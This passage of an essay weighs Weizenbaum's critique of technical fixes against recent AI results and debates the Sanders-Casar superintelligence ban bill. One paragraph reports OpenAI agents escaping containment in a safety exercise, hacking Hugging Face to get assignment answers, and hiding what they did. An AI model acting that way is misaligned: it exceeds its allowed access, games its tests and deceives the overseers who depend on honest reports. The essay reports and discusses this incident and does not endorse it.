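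More recent figures show that AI use is widespread but often infrequent. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of American employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. According to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026), a quarter of American businesses use AI, compared with more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms.

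In 1972 Weizenbaum compared much of the computer industry to an island where people make a living by "taking in each other's laundry". Programming is one of the things AI does best, so computing firms that use AI to write more software may simply have the clearest need for it, even if they resemble the people on Weizenbaum's island.

McKinsey (August 2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on their operating profit, no more than before. One would expect this if many of them had bought AI first and were still looking for a use. But a company may instead be using AI to improve its service, or competition may force it to pass the savings on to customers. The figure is also the companies' own estimate, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI. Still, the models got much better while the share stayed flat, so weak models probably aren't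 the main obstacle.

The economist Paul David described a similar delay in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). American factories at first used electric motors to drive the same shafts and belts that steam engines had driven, and gained little. The large gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners gave each machine its own motor and rebuilt their factories around the flow of work. If AI follows this pattern, companies will eventually find problems for it to solve, and Weizenbaum's phrase will describe only an early stage. But the factories gained most by reorganising work, which is close to what Weizenbaum meant by a social invention.

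Organisations can also start with a specific task. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied about 5,000 customer-support agents as their company introduced a program that suggested replies during live chats. With the program, agents resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average, and beginners improved more. This fits the last step in the order of inquiry that Weizenbaum described to ben-Aaron, where someone has found a problem for which the computer seems well suited, though he would also have wanted someone to ask why so many customers needed help.

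### What AI has solved

The best answer to the charge that AI merely covers up problems is that it has solved some very hard ones. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

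This proof is not a technological fix. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the hypothesis was true, and now they know. They had agreed for more than a century on what the question was and what would count as an answer, and the answer did not require anyone to give up money, power or a habit.

AI has also helped with its own faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic look for ways to make small open models behave better. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is strong evidence for the kind of remedy Weizenbaum mocked. If an AI agent can find a training method that makes a model deceive people less, it matters little that the remedy is technical.

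The results are much worse when there is nothing to measure. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77 percent for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. A later model may do better, so this isn't proof that machines can't judge. But somebody had already chosen and defined the failures that the agents handled successfully in August, and choosing them was part of the work.

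### Poverty, loneliness and climate policy

Some parts of a social problem can be defined as clearly as the failures in that experiment. In 2020 the government of Togo wanted to send emergency cash to poor people during the pandemic but had no register of who was poor. In *Machine Learning and Phone Data Can Improve Targeting of Humanitarian Aid*, Emily Aiken and colleagues (2022) trained a program to estimate people's poverty from their mobile phone records. It wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer people than the methods the government was considering, which were to choose recipients by location or occupation. People who needed the money got it because of this program, and it would be unreasonable to fault the program because they were still poor.

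The researchers also estimated that the program would wrongly exclude 9 to 35 percent more people than a full register of households, which Togo did not have. A register is an ordinary administrative reform, and it would have worked better than the AI, but nobody could have compiled one in time. With either method, the government would still have had to decide how much to give and whom to tax for it.

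Loneliness is harder to define. A companion chatbot may lower someone's score on a questionnaire, as some of the trials found, but people disagree about whether the score is what matters. A daughter might be relieved that her father has something to talk to in the evening, while her brother thinks the family has abandoned their father. A more capable chatbot would not settle this disagreement, and might make it worse by being better company than the father's children are.

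Climate policy is the best argument against separating technical problems from political ones too sharply. The price of solar panels fell by about 90 percent during the 2010s. That made it easier for governments to cut coal use, because they no longer had to ask voters to pay so much more for electricity. An invention that makes a sacrifice smaller can therefore reduce the conflict over who should bear it. A much cheaper battery, designed with the help of AI, could do the same.

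But governments helped make solar panels cheap by subsidising early buyers, so the technology also depended on politics. Some conflicts will remain however good the batteries are. A coal town will still want compensation, and poor countries will still ask rich ones to pay for flood defences. The better climate models that OpenAI mentions would help engineers plan those defences, but would do little to persuade a government that already accepts the forecasts and has chosen not to act.

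### Asking "Do we need these things?" in Congress

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which applies a version of Weizenbaum's question about data banks to AI. Sanders had already proposed halting the construction of data centres until Congress acted, in the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). In an interview carried by Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), he asked, "Do we really want to develop a super intelligence" that could act independently of human control, and answered that he did not think so.

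*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban such systems, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison.

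The sponsors could cite a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents hacked another company, Hugging Face, to find the answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they had done. Several employees of AI companies support the bill. One, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". In 1986 Weizenbaum asked computer professionals to act together in withdrawing their help from dangerous projects, whereas these employees want a law that would also bind their colleagues and competitors.

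The case against the bill is also serious. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argued that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families because of largely speculative risks. It added that China would not stop, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger. The incident at Hugging Face makes "speculative" sound too dismissive, though agents that cheat on an assignment are still far from disempowering humanity. The point about China is stronger, because the bill calls for international agreements but its domestic ban would not wait for them.

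Gary Marcus is a well-known critic of the AI industry, but in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Marcus (2026) opposed the bill, objecting that it was permanent, unilateral and too broad. He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary and has long wanted a federal AI agency. He prefers a proposal by Anthony Aguirre, a campaigner for AI safety, that would let companies keep developing narrow tools but require them to show an independent authority that they could control anything more powerful. Marcus and ITIF both responded to the announcement of 3 September, before the sponsors had released the full text.

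The bill's text also bans any system with a "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait listed is the capacity to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that the sponsors themselves say today's models can automate such research. By their own description, then, the bill would make it illegal to possess AI that companies already have. Sanders and Casar could reply that today's models are dangerous enough to justify this, but a summary about a future superintelligence does not prepare the public for a ban on existing models.

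This problem shows how hard it is to turn Weizenbaum's question, "Do we need these things?", into law. A court can't enforce that question, so the sponsors had to define which systems count. Somebody will then have to test whether a model matches human performance or greatly accelerates research, and Marcus thinks the sponsors are naive about how complicated such tests are. Experts would again be arguing about measurements, as they did about data banks, but this time elected politicians would already have said what they wanted to prevent.

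In September, when Republicans controlled Congress, Fortune said the bill was unlikely to pass. Democrats won both houses in November, and *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Transformer, November 2026) judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, although President Trump would still have to sign it. Casar now wants to begin with a "skinny bill" against AI that designs and builds better AI.

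Both sides have argued mostly about the danger of superintelligence, and much less about what it would be for. ITIF mentions medical breakthroughs but does not explain which would require a system that matches people at nearly everything and which a narrower system could deliver. A federal agency could ask a company to answer that question in writing before approving the company's next model.
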